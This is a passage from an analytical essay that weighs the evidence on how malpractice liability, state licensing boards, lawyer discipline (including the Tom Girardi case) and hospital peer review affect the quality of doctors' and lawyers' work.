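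The incentive to take care also depends on what happens to doctors who do good work. In the New York sample, patients filed claims after 0.13% of all hospital stays. A negligently injured patient was therefore about 12 times as likely to file a claim as the average patient, so negligence raised a doctor's risk of facing one. But negligent injuries were rare, and most claims came from patients who had not suffered one. A doctor who faced a claim could reasonably doubt that it showed negligence.

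Studdert and colleagues' reviewers supported patients more often, finding errors in 63% of claims. They read the insurers' full files, which contained more than hospital records do, and counted errors rather than negligence. In earlier studies that Studdert and colleagues summarize, 40% to 80% of claims were judged to lack merit. In any case, nearly all patients injured by negligence never file a claim, so the system fails to penalize negligence far more often than it imposes a penalty wrongly.

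Liability in the laboratory market never failed, whereas a malpractice payment follows perhaps one negligent injury in ninety.

Paid claims are concentrated among a few doctors. In a 2016 study of ten years of records from a national data bank, Studdert and colleagues found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims. Doctors with several paid claims were also more likely to have another. Some of these doctors work in risky specialties or with very ill patients, and some are probably unlucky, but a record of repeated claims is still informative. Insurers who price by group make little use of that record, but a licensing board can take it into account.

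### What doctors do after an accusation

Doctors take lawsuits seriously even though the expected penalties are small. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate that about three-quarters of American doctors will face a malpractice allegation at some point, and that the average doctor spends 11% of their career with a claim open. Many say they practise defensive medicine, which means ordering tests, choosing treatments or refusing patients to avoid lawsuits rather than to benefit the patient. Ordering an unneeded scan is the "positive" form, and turning away a high-risk patient is the "negative" form. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis in which about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practised it in some form. But a doctor who orders one cautious scan a year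 could count, so this figure is a poor guide to how much care is defensive.

Carroll and colleagues measured the reaction directly by combining malpractice reports with records of every emergency department visit in Florida. They compared accused doctors with similar colleagues who had not been accused. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, any gap that opened after the accusation would show its effect. Patients rarely choose their emergency doctor, so the researchers could largely rule out that patients had heard about the accusation and gone elsewhere.

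After an accusation, doctors handled 9% fewer cases than their colleagues and spent 5% more on each. They ordered more laboratory tests and scans. Some left the hospital where the alleged negligence occurred for a similar one. Hospitals giving accused doctors fewer shifts might partly explain the fall in cases, but not the extra tests.

The increase in testing looks more like a response to alarm than a sign that doctors had learned from a mistake. Accused doctors treated all kinds of patients more intensively, whereas a doctor who had learned from an accusation over a pregnant patient should have changed how she treated pregnant patients most of all. Doctors reacted just as strongly to claims that ended without payment as to expensive ones, and those with several accusations reacted no more than those with one. The extra care also included scans that other researchers consider of low value,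 though Carroll and colleagues couldn't assess all of it, so some patients may have benefited.

In China, doctors' reactions to malpractice suits seem to be short-lived. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, linked insurance records to malpractice lawsuits in one city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations, and ordered more diagnostic tests and traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' outcomes did not improve. Doctors in departments not named in the lawsuit reacted too, more strongly if their work was similar to the accused department's. All these changes faded within ten weeks.

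Doctors in the Chinese study reacted about equally whether the hospital won or lost the lawsuit, and far more strongly when someone violently assaulted a colleague. Doctors learn nothing about treating patients from an assault, so the comparison supports Fang and colleagues' view that fear, not money, drove the reaction. In Florida, by contrast, the fall in accused doctors' caseloads persisted. This may be because the Florida doctors faced accusations themselves, while many of the Chinese doctors were reacting to someone else's lawsuit.

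Both studies concern specific deterrence or the closely related reaction to a colleague's case. Neither can show whether the constant threat of lawsuits makes all doctors more careful, because that threat would affect accused doctors and their unaccused colleagues alike, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

### More liability, less liability

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of general deterrence, which examined how the level of liability relates to the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. In obstetrics, 9 studies found no association and 7 found limited evidence of one. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as safety indicators and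 patient satisfaction, 7 found no association and 5 found limited evidence of one. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

Malpractice suits may still affect care. The most common natural experiment is a state law that caps damages for pain and suffering. Carroll and colleagues report that such caps reduce payments by 20% to 30%, while evidence that they reduce the number of claims is weaker. In the estimate above, a cap would lower the expected payment for a negligent injury from about $5,800 to between $4,100 and $4,600. But the insurer pays that money, and the doctor would still face almost the same chance of being accused, the same lost days and the same worry. A study could therefore find that caps have no effect even if abolishing malpractice suits would make doctors much less careful.

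Doctors may not notice the change, either. Sage and Underhill, in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, point out that doctors tend to know little about the law in their state and that their fears barely correspond to their actual legal risk. Rumours and anecdotes may influence them more. Sage and Underhill suspect that Mello and colleagues biased the results towards finding no effect by pooling subtle legal changes with other measures of liability.

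They also worry about cause and effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Bad care produces claims, so places with worse doctors may have more claims. Even if the threat of being sued made those doctors somewhat better, a researcher might see high liability alongside mediocre care and conclude that liability didn't help. Studies of changes in the law avoid most of this problem.

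A null result can also be too imprecise to mean much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study of a damage cap estimates no change in deaths, with a margin of error from a 10% fall to a 10% rise. That result would be compatible with a 5% rise, which would be a serious harm. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that studies of state laws often have this problem, because a limited number of states change their law and those states differ in many ways. They don't discard a null result or treat it as proof of no effect.

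Deaths are also a crude measure, since most medical mistakes don't kill anyone. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) looked instead at preventable injuries in hospitals and found that they became more common after states capped damages. An earlier draft, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom described in the online journal Jotwell in 2015, compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. A broad range of preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the five states. The increase was gradual, so studies that covered only the first years after a cap could have missed it. Zabinski and Black found no matching rise in deaths.

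This is some of the best evidence that malpractice law deters poor care, but it has weaknesses. The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which omit many injuries, and billing practices can change. Zabinski and Black concede that something else in the five states might have caused the increase. It's also puzzling that doctors would become less careful when a cap mainly saves their insurers money. Hospitals may be part of the explanation, since many carry some of their own malpractice risk, and a hospital that expects smaller payments may spend less on preventing infections or falls. In that case, the law was deterring hospitals more than individual doctors.

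Courtemanche and Garuccio's review is the broadest, covering more than 100 pieces of evidence, and is more favourable to caps. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce the use of many services and increase the supply of doctors without harming patients. If doctors provide less care and patients do just as well, some of the earlier care was probably defensive. But the evidence on the classic examples of defensive care is surprisingly weak. Studies of scans and other diagnostic tests gave mixed results, and for intensive obstetric procedures, 10 results showed reductions, 10 showed increases and 30 were null.

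The claim that patients come to no harm also depends heavily on null results, which Courtemanche and Garuccio treat as ambiguous. Besides Zabinski and Black's study, their review includes one that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps and another that found more complications in childbirth. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from limits on liability. The paper discloses the grant and states that the views are the authors' own, but it has not been peer reviewed. These facts don't make its counts wrong, but they are reasons to give its overall verdict on safety less weight than the individual studies behind it.

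### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

A cap on damages limits what plaintiffs can recover without changing what counts as negligence. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed the standard for negligence. American courts once compared a doctor with other doctors in the same area, and many states later switched to a national standard. In a 2015 draft of the study, Frakes and Jena count roughly 16 states that switched during the period they examined.

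The switch raised the legal standard in states where doctors had been providing worse care than the national norm and lowered it in states where care had been better. Frakes and Jena could therefore test whether care improved when the standard rose, worsened when it fell, or both.

They found that care appeared to improve where the standard rose, but found no sign that it got worse where the standard fell. A doctor who already does more than the law requires has no need to cut back when the requirement drops, and may have habits, equipment and colleagues that keep her working as before. Changes in the legal standard seem to have affected only doctors whose care was close to the minimum it set.

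The same researchers found no decline in quality after damage caps. In the draft, they report that the estimates clustered fairly tightly around zero, so imprecision is a less likely explanation for this null result than it might be for others. They argue that a standard based on custom mostly requires what doctors already do, so changing the penalty for falling below it will have little effect on the average doctor. Zabinski and Black's results are hard to reconcile with this, though the two studies used different states, periods and measures of harm.

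If Frakes and Jena are right, the content of the standard of care matters more than the size of the penalty. A court's judgment can improve competence by spreading knowledge of what good doctors elsewhere are doing, even though the court didn't produce that knowledge. But a national standard can improve care in a lagging region only if other regions are already ahead of it.

### Patients who could not sue

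The closest thing to an experiment without malpractice liability comes from American military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a legal rule that barred active-duty service members from suing over negligent treatment at military facilities. Their spouses and children could sue over treatment at the same facilities, and both groups could sue over treatment at civilian hospitals.

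Frakes and Gruber compared service members with their families at both military and civilian hospitals, because soldiers are younger and fitter than many other patients and may need different care. If soldiers received less care than their relatives only at military hospitals, where they could not sue, then their inability to sue was a likely cause. The closure of some base hospitals also helped, because it moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

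Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, attributes much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests. A 5% saving would be large in a national health budget, but it is modest given the claim that three-quarters of doctors practise defensively.

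Fear of lawsuits can reduce treatment as well as increase it. In a later study of military births, described in MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, Frakes and Gruber found that doctors performed about 4% more caesarean sections when the mother could not sue. An operation can itself go wrong, and Gruber explained that a doctor who fears blame for what she does may do less. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that immunity from suits had no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies in that study.

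The military results are evidence against the idea that patients get competent treatment only because they can sue. But the doctors in these hospitals still faced other checks. They needed a licence and worked under superior officers, their colleagues could review their cases, and the hospital could restrict what they did. They also treated service members' families on the same wards, and those patients could sue, although the claim would be against the government. Doctors who have learned to examine these patients properly are unlikely to use a different method on service members.

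Sage and Underhill add that doctors have motives to provide good care that don't depend on outside checks: they care about their patients, take pride in mastering their field and value their reputation. They warn that the threat of blame may crowd out some of these motives and discourage doctors from admitting mistakes that others could learn from. Such motives might have kept care in military hospitals good even without supervision. Frakes and Gruber could not separate the effect of these motives from that of supervision, because the patients they studied lacked only the right to sue and the rest of the system stayed in place.

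## Licensing boards and professional discipline

The military doctors whose patients could not sue still needed a licence. A licensing board decides who may enter the profession and can later restrict or revoke a doctor's licence. Unlike a malpractice court, it can stop a dangerous doctor from treating more patients.

### Admission

A doctor who wants a full licence in California must earn a medical degree, pass the national licensing examinations and complete several years of supervised training. Most people who fall short do so long before they apply, when a medical school rejects them or they fail an examination. The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) records 6,640 new physicians' licences and no refusals in the year to June 2025. The board had refused four applicants the year before. It gave probationary licences, which carry conditions, to 11 applicants it had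 doubts about.

Screening is easier to see in law, where around half of the people who take California's bar exam in a typical July fail it, though they can try again.

### From complaint to order

California's medical board oversees about 155,000 doctors and has 15 members, eight of them doctors and seven members of the public. Its staff first check whether a complaint falls within the board's powers. If the complaint concerns quality of care, they ask the patient to release the medical records, and a doctor working as a consultant reads them and advises whether to investigate. Investigators then interview the people involved, and an expert reviewer, normally a practising doctor in the same specialty, assesses the care.

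If the evidence seems strong enough, the state Attorney General's office files a formal charge, called an accusation. An administrative law judge hears contested cases and proposes a decision, which a panel of board members adopts or changes. Many doctors settle before a hearing. The final order may revoke or suspend the licence, put the doctor on probation, require training or issue a public reprimand. *About Physician Discipline*, published by the Federation of State Medical Boards, describes much the same procedure and penalties across the country.

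Few complaints lead to a formal accusation. In the year to June 2025, California's board received 9,707 complaints. Its complaint unit closed 7,584 without further action and sent 1,012 to investigators. The Attorney General's office filed 239 accusations. Cases take years, so these figures don't follow a single group of complaints, but they show the rough proportions.

The Medical Board of California could not act on about a third of the complaints it closed, mostly because they were outside its powers. Staff found no violation in another 1,489. They closed 1,439, or 19%, because the person who complained did not respond. Some of those patients had probably lost interest, and others may not have understood that the board needed their permission to see the records. In January 2025 the board set up a unit that offers interviews to people who complain about the quality of care. The unit had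 interviewed 1,331 of them by the end of June 2026, according to the board's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026).

Cases that went through the Attorney General's office in the year to June 2026 took an average of 1,131 days, or just over three years. A doctor can usually keep practising during that time. The board can ask for an emergency suspension, but it obtained only 30 interim suspension orders in the year to June 2025. Delays may get worse, because complaints rose by 24% in the latest year, to 12,047, and the complaint unit's backlog grew by 72%.

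### Who complains, and what boards punish

Members of the public made 65% of the complaints in the 2025 report. California law also requires insurers, hospitals and others to report certain events, such as malpractice settlements, and those reports accounted for 7%. Other licensed professionals and professional societies made only 109 complaints, about 1%, and only 28 of those concerned negligence or incompetence. A doctor's colleagues can judge her work much better than her patients can, yet they almost never complain to the board. Some take their concerns to the hospital instead, and a hospital that disciplines a doctor may have to report the discipline to the board.

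The board therefore relies heavily on patients to notice poor care. They made three-quarters of the 4,588 complaints about negligence or incompetence.

The table shows what the board punished in the same year. It includes penalties for doctors who broke the terms of an earlier probation, but not citations, which resemble traffic tickets.

| Type of case | Actions | Share | Licence revoked or surrendered |
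|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence or incompetence | 136 | 37% | 44 |
| Unprofessional conduct | 79 | 22% | 20 |
| Inappropriate prescribing | 41 | 11% | 15 |
| Doctor's own abuse of drugs or alcohol | 41 | 11% | 12 |
| Sexual misconduct | 21 | 6% | 10 |
| Mental or physical illness | 19 | 5% | 12 |
| Criminal conviction | 12 | 3% | 5 |
| Fraud | 11 | 3% | 7 |
| Unlicensed activity | 4 | 1% | 1 |
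| All | 364 | 100% | 126 |

Competence was the largest single category. If inappropriate prescribing also counts as poor care, the share rises to nearly half, though some doctors who overprescribe opioids are knowingly selling drugs. Fraud and criminal convictions together made up 6%. "Unprofessional conduct" is too broad to divide between dishonesty, paperwork and other faults.

The board penalizes paperwork violations mainly through citations. It issued 609 citations in the year to June 2026, up from 179 the year before, and 569 of the 609 followed audits of doctors' continuing education. Counting citations with the other penalties would make the board appear to have become far stricter, but most of the increase concerned missing course credits.

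The 136 actions for negligence or incompetence amount to about 0.9 per 1,000 doctors. The board received 446 reports of malpractice settlements that year, but only 12 of its disciplinary actions were for gross negligence or incompetence that had killed or seriously injured a patient. A settlement does not prove negligence, and one mistake by a good doctor may be a poor reason to end a career. Even so, discipline for poor care is rare enough that a doctor could reasonably ignore the risk.

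Even when discipline doesn't deter other doctors, a board can protect patients by stopping a doctor from practising. In California, 40 doctors lost their licences in the year to June 2026, and another 90 gave theirs up while facing or expecting charges. Those 130 can no longer legally treat patients in the state.

### Ohio and Indiana

Boards vary widely in how often they take such steps. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen in 2024, Oshel and Steinbrook compared boards using the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database to which boards must report disciplinary actions. They counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions, restrictions and surrenders during an investigation. They then divided each board's yearly average by the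 number of doctors it licensed, and ranked only boards with at least 5,000 doctors.

Ohio's medical board took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors a year, the highest rate among 54 boards, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17, the lowest. California's main board ranked 24th, at 0.73. The average across all boards was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021, although the pandemic may have affected both periods.

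Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors in one state are worse than doctors in another, and infer that the differences come from the boards. This is an assumption, since they did not measure the quality of care, but it is hard to avoid for Ohio and Indiana. Indiana's board took 16 serious actions in three years. At Ohio's rate, it would have taken about 175. Chance can't explain this elevenfold gap, and nobody has suggested that Ohio's doctors are that much worse. For boards closer together in the ranking, differences between doctors, patients or reporting could matter more.

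The ranking also depends on which actions count as serious. Oshel and Steinbrook exclude probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable, so a board that prefers probation will look lax. California put 121 doctors on probation in its latest year, almost as many as lost or gave up their licences. Its board does enforce probation in some cases. Between April and June 2026, it issued seven orders to stop practising for breaches of probation, and earlier cases over such breaches ended in four revocations.

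Another difficulty is that the rates are per licence rather than per doctor. Dividing the average of 1,245 serious actions a year by the national rate gives about 1.5 million licences, but the United States has roughly 1.1 million licensed doctors. A doctor with licences in three states is counted three times. Counting this way lowers the rate for a board that licenses many doctors who live and work elsewhere.

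Boards can also fail to report their actions. Oshel and Steinbrook found no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, and the data bank confirmed that the board had reported none. But the Pennsylvania Department of State lists 5 revocations, 17 suspensions and 11 voluntary surrenders that year. Its figures may include other licensees, such as physician assistants, which could explain why they were about double Oshel and Steinbrook's in 2021 and 2022, but probably not why the board reported no actions in 2023. Still, if half of the 33 actions concerned doctors, Pennsylvania's three-year rate would rise only from 0.26 to about 0.35, close to the bottom.

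Boards and researchers who work with them offer other explanations for the differences. *Learning from Leading Peers* (2025), an interview study of seven boards, mentions state laws, a lack of staff and money, uncertainty about which behaviour calls for severe discipline, and concern about undue scrutiny of doctors. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026), in *Empowering Change*, note that people disagree about whether Public Citizen's figures are good evidence of problems in particular states. These are fair reasons to be cautious about blaming board members, but patients in Indiana are no safer if their board is inactive because of its budget rather than its attitude.

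*Learning from Leading Peers* reports that more than 4,000 doctors nationally, or about 4 in every 1,000, face some form of discipline each year. Less than a quarter of the cases involve what it calls egregious wrongdoing, such as sexual abuse, needless invasive procedures or improper prescribing of controlled drugs. Doctors who commit such acts typically continue for years and harm several patients before anyone stops them.

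Because comparisons between states can't show how many doctors deserve discipline, Oshel and Steinbrook also looked at doctors with bad records. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments in the data bank, and 75% of them had never faced board action. The FSMB objects that malpractice payments are an unreliable guide to competence, because they depend on a doctor's specialty, patients and location, and because insurers sometimes settle weak claims. That is a good reason not to discipline a doctor automatically after a fifth payment, but a weaker reason not to investigate. The FSMB itself says that some boards open an investigation after a certain number of settlements.

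The objection also doesn't apply to judgements by other doctors. Hospitals and similar bodies had reported 933 doctors as an immediate threat to health or safety, but only 54% of those doctors had ever faced action from a licensing board.

Some boards may not know about these records. In 2023, a board could receive automatic alerts from the data bank for $2.50 per doctor a year, but 32 boards had enrolled none of their doctors. The FSMB runs its own alert service, which covers discipline in other states, so these boards still had some information.

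### Lawyers and the case of Tom Girardi

In most American states, the highest court has the final power to admit and disbar lawyers, and a bar authority under its supervision investigates complaints. Clients complain most often that their lawyer neglected the case or didn't return calls. The most serious cases usually involve clients' money, which a lawyer must keep in a separate trust account.

About 2.5 of every 1,000 lawyers were publicly disciplined in 2018, according to an American Bar Association survey. The 364 actions against California doctors come to 2.3 per 1,000. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the two professions classify penalties differently and the survey's figure excludes private reprimands of lawyers.

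Professional rules require lawyers to be competent, but disciplinary authorities usually leave isolated mistakes to malpractice suits, which rarely succeed over poor advocacy. A mediocre trial lawyer who answers calls, meets deadlines and doesn't misuse clients' money is therefore unlikely to be disciplined or to lose a malpractice suit.

A disciplinary system can fail even when a lawyer steals, as it did with Tom Girardi. He was one of the best-known trial lawyers in California, partly because of his role in the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. His firm received injured clients' settlements and was supposed to pass the money on after deducting fees and costs. One client had suffered severe burns in a gas pipeline explosion. Girardi settled the case for $53 million and told the family he had settled for $7.25 million.

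Girardi's clients could see that he had won a large sum but not how large, so even a grateful client might have been a victim. Many became suspicious when payments arrived late or not at all. In 2022, the State Bar of California disclosed that it had opened 205 disciplinary matters concerning Girardi over about four decades. None had led to public discipline before his firm collapsed, so a new client who looked him up would have found a clean record.

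Other lawyers and a federal judge eventually exposed Girardi. In late 2020, a Chicago firm that had worked with him told the judge that settlement money was missing. The money belonged to the families of people killed in the 2018 crash of a Lion Air jet off Indonesia. The judge froze Girardi's assets. The California Supreme Court disbarred him in 2022, a jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2024, and a judge sentenced him in 2025 to more than seven years in prison.

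Reviews commissioned by the State Bar described mistakes in investigations going back decades and found that Girardi had cultivated people inside the organization with gifts, meals and travel. Some of those who handled complaints against him had ties to him.

Clients noticed the fault and pursued it repeatedly, but the expected penalty stayed low because the body that judged their complaints didn't uphold them. More complaints from better-informed clients would have done little good. A judge whom Girardi had not befriended finally stopped him, acting on evidence from lawyers who could read the accounts.

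California has since made lawyers register their client trust accounts with the State Bar each year. In 2023 it became the last state to adopt a rule requiring lawyers to report certain serious misconduct by other lawyers. Either measure might have exposed Girardi sooner, although he had lied to clients about a settlement and might also have lied on the registration form.

### Whether licensing raises quality

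Boards also decide who gets a licence, but disciplinary figures are little help in measuring the effect of that power. To measure it, researchers need places or periods in which people could practise without a licence. Those are hard to find in modern medicine, so some of the best evidence is a century old.

In 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, and many had no formal training. Over the next four decades, states and cities began to require licences at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) compared maternal deaths before and after each change with deaths in places that had not changed their rules. It found that licensing reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7%.

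The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger. If midwives attended half of all births and their patients were as likely to die as doctors' patients, a 7% fall in total deaths would require a fall of about 14% among midwives' patients. Better hygiene is a plausible explanation, since infection was a leading cause of maternal death and midwives could learn to prevent much of it. But places that introduced licensing may also have been improving their hospitals or water supply, a problem that the staggered timing of the laws reduces but doesn't remove.

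Modern studies mostly compare stricter licensing with looser licensing, and their results are less favourable. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied a large website where customers hire plumbers, electricians and other home-service workers. The site displayed a worker's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could test whether customers became more likely to hire a worker once the licence appeared. The licence made little difference, while prices and reviews mattered a great deal. Stricter state rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the site.

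Reviews and repeat business both measure client approval. A customer can tell whether the electrician was punctual and the lights work, but not whether the wiring behind the wall could start a fire. If most of the faults that licensing prevents are hidden, this study would miss most of the benefit of licensing. It is stronger evidence of what customers care about than of safety.

An older study of dentistry avoids this problem by using dentists' examinations instead of patients' opinions. The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter and looser licensing of dentists. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with healthier teeth.

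These findings are compatible. Requiring midwives to know something about infection excluded or retrained dangerous practitioners. The dentists in the later study all had a degree and a licence, and making the examination harder for already competent dentists may have done little except make them scarcer. Frakes and Jena's work on malpractice standards is consistent with this, since a higher standard seemed to improve care only where doctors had been falling short of it.

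### Professionals judging their own

If strict entry rules mainly make practitioners scarce, existing practitioners benefit. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that most boards work this way. She spent years attending board meetings in Tennessee. In her account, board members impose needless barriers on newcomers, including people who want to braid hair for a living, but repeatedly give second chances to colleagues who have harmed patients or clients. She attributes this less to corruption than to board members identifying with the professional in front of them, whose livelihood is at stake, when future patients are not present.

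Allensworth found that about 85% of American licensing boards must by law have a majority of members from the profession they regulate. Such boards can use their power to restrict competition. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, ordered people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015, the US Supreme Court held that such a board is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

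Medical boards have a similar make-up. When Arizona legislators proposed giving public members a majority on regulatory boards, the Arizona Medical Board (2025) noted that no American medical board had more public members than professional ones, and a doctor on the board moved to oppose the bill. Even public seats may go to health professionals. The Arizona Medical Board's *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) lists a registered nurse among the public members.

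Some people inside the system describe the leniency that Allensworth saw. One participant in *Learning from Leading Peers* recalled a panel that did not believe patients enough to act against "one of their own fellow doctors". In McIntosh and colleagues' survey, 64% of board members and staff agreed that boards need to improve how they investigate and judge egregious wrongdoing. The survey went to people attending a conference with a workshop on that subject, and people already worried about the problem may have been more likely to reply.

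A medical board that replaced doctors with members of the public would still need medical knowledge to judge whether a surgeon's technique was acceptable. Oshel and Steinbrook suggest that boards have far fewer doctors as members and hire independent doctors as consultants. The consultants might share the profession's sympathies, but the board would make the final decision.

Allensworth's critics can reply that she, like Public Citizen, judges boards mostly by what they do after admission. Nobody counts the untrained people who never opened a clinic because they could not get a licence, and the midwife study suggests that keeping such people out, or making them train, can save lives. If admission works well, discipline should be rare, so a low disciplinary rate could mean either that the board is lax or that its doctors are good.

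This defence is convincing for medicine but very weak for hair braiding, where an untrained worker can do little harm and the customer can see the result. Allensworth similarly would abolish licensing for many occupations but keep it for professions such as medicine, with less control by the profession itself. The defence also doesn't excuse failing to act against doctors whom hospitals have already called an immediate threat.

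A test at the start of a career also cannot show that a doctor is still competent decades later. About 14,000 of California's active doctors are 75 or older, and many passed their licensing examinations half a century ago. American boards require continuing education but do not routinely re-examine doctors. California's recent audits checked whether doctors had completed that education. Attending courses is a much weaker test than passing a licensing examination.

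## Peer review by colleagues in hospitals

Licensing boards rarely re-examine a doctor's skill, but a hospital must decide every few years whether she may keep treating patients there. It asks other doctors to help with that decision. They can read the full medical record and don't have to wait for a patient to complain.

### Privileges and how a hospital limits them

Besides a licence, a doctor needs "clinical privileges", which allow her to provide specific services at a particular hospital. A surgeon may have privileges to repair hernias but not to operate on hearts. Before granting privileges, the hospital checks her training, malpractice history and references. It must also look her up in the federal National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). According to the NPDB's *Hospitals*, hospitals are the only health care organizations that federal law requires to do this, both when a doctor applies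 and every two years afterwards.

Hospitals set many of the other rules in their own bylaws. Federal hospitals for veterans share a policy, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in detail in *Veterans Health Care* (2026). These hospitals renew doctors' privileges every three years and monitor the doctors in between. Concerns about a doctor can come from routine monitoring, a colleague's review of a case, an incident report, a malpractice claim or a patient's complaint.

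If a doctor may pose an imminent danger, the hospital's leaders should immediately suspend some or all of her privileges (a summary suspension). If she can fix the problem without risk to patients, they can monitor her future work against stated goals for a set period. For more serious concerns, they order a review of her past cases. Three outside practitioners, usually from her specialty, read her patients' records and judge whether the care met generally accepted standards. The leaders may then return her to ordinary monitoring, review her work further, or recommend limiting or revoking her privileges. She can ask for a hearing, and the hospital's director makes the final decision.

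Hospitals remove doctors much less often than they monitor them. At five veterans' hospitals, GAO identified 104 doctors and other practitioners with possible problems between January 2020 and July 2024. The hospitals carried out 71 periods of special monitoring, but proposed only nine restrictions or revocations of privileges for doctors and dentists.

Doctors in a department hold regular morbidity and mortality conferences to discuss deaths and complications. Those who treated the patient explain what happened so that everyone in the room can learn from it. The conference can't restrict anyone's privileges, but embarrassment in front of colleagues may itself be a penalty, and a worrying case may lead to a separate review.

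### Immunity in exchange for reports

Reviewers may be judging a competitor. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in a local clinic and set up a rival practice. Doctors from the clinic, who made up most of the staff at the town's only hospital, later moved to end his privileges there, citing poor care. He resigned and sued. A jury found that the doctors had violated antitrust law, and the trial court awarded him nearly $2 million for the violations. In 1988, the US Supreme Court rejected the doctors' argument that Oregon's system of peer review exempted them from antitrust law.

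By then Congress had passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, because it believed that the threat of such damages discouraged doctors from judging their colleagues. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2021), protects reviewers from most claims for damages, though not from civil rights claims, if they meet four conditions. They must reasonably believe that they are furthering good care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair procedure, and reasonably believe that the facts justify the action. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. To satisfy the fairness condition, a hospital can, among other things, choose a hearing panel whose members don't compete directly with the doctor. The Act also protects anyone who gives the reviewers information, unless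 that person knows it is false.

This protection is strong. In 2004, a jury awarded more than $360 million to Lawrence Poliner, a Dallas cardiologist whose hospital had restricted his privileges. Other cardiologists had reviewed 44 of his cases and criticized his care in more than half. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 2008, holding that the reviewers' motives didn't matter if their belief was reasonable. Disciplined doctors still sue with some frequency, with claims that include defamation and breach of contract, according to Relias Media's *The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*.

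In return for this protection, hospitals must report certain actions to the data bank. Licensing boards and other hospitals can see the reports, but a patient choosing a surgeon cannot. Most states also keep a review committee's own records out of malpractice suits. Secrecy may help doctors speak frankly about a colleague, but outsiders can seldom check whether they did.

### Leaving without a record

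A hospital must report a restriction on a doctor's privileges if it results from concerns about her competence or conduct and lasts more than 30 days. The table applies the rules in NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* to some common situations.

| Event | Must the hospital report it? |
|---|---|
| A suspension for poor care ends after 30 days | No |
| The same suspension ends after 31 days | Yes |
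| For 60 days, a colleague must watch or approve the doctor's operations because of doubts about her skill | Yes |
| For 60 days, a colleague reads her records after each operation | No |
| She resigns for personal reasons before any investigation | No |
| She resigns for personal reasons during an investigation | Yes |
| She resigns in return for the hospital's not investigating | Yes |
| She loses her privileges because her specialty certification has expired | No |

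A hospital that suspends a surgeon for 30 days or less does not have to report it. If the suspension lasts longer, every hospital where she later applies will see a report. A suspension may be short because the concerns turned out to be unfounded. But only two of the 23 outside reviews that followed suspensions in GAO's sample finished within 30 days, so a hospital that wants to avoid a report will often have to lift the suspension before the reviewers finish.

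*She felt 'like a human septic tank.'* (2023), an investigation by the New York news outlet Gothamist, describes how Thomas Byrne, a gynaecologist, lost his New York licence in 1991 and later practised in Oklahoma. In 2004, one hospital there temporarily suspended his privileges, then told him it had nothing to report because it had resolved the matter within 30 days. At another, Craig General, the medical director kept a file that listed at least eight of Byrne's cases. None of them appears to have involved the four patients who sued over operations at that hospital. A colleague who sees many of a surgeon's records has a much better chance than a single injured patient of telling bad luck from a pattern of poor surgery.

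The director warned Byrne in 2005 that another bladder injury might lead the hospital to restrict one type of hysterectomy. About a month later, Byrne performed that operation on a patient who later sued him for injuring her. The director then wrote that Byrne would do no more of these operations, "the privilege of which you have voluntarily denied yourself." Byrne resigned soon afterwards. According to an attorney's account in court records, the hospital agreed to tell anyone who asked for a reference that he had held privileges in good standing. By 2007, he was practising in New Mexico. He did not answer Gothamist's questions, and Gothamist could not see his file because the data bank is confidential.

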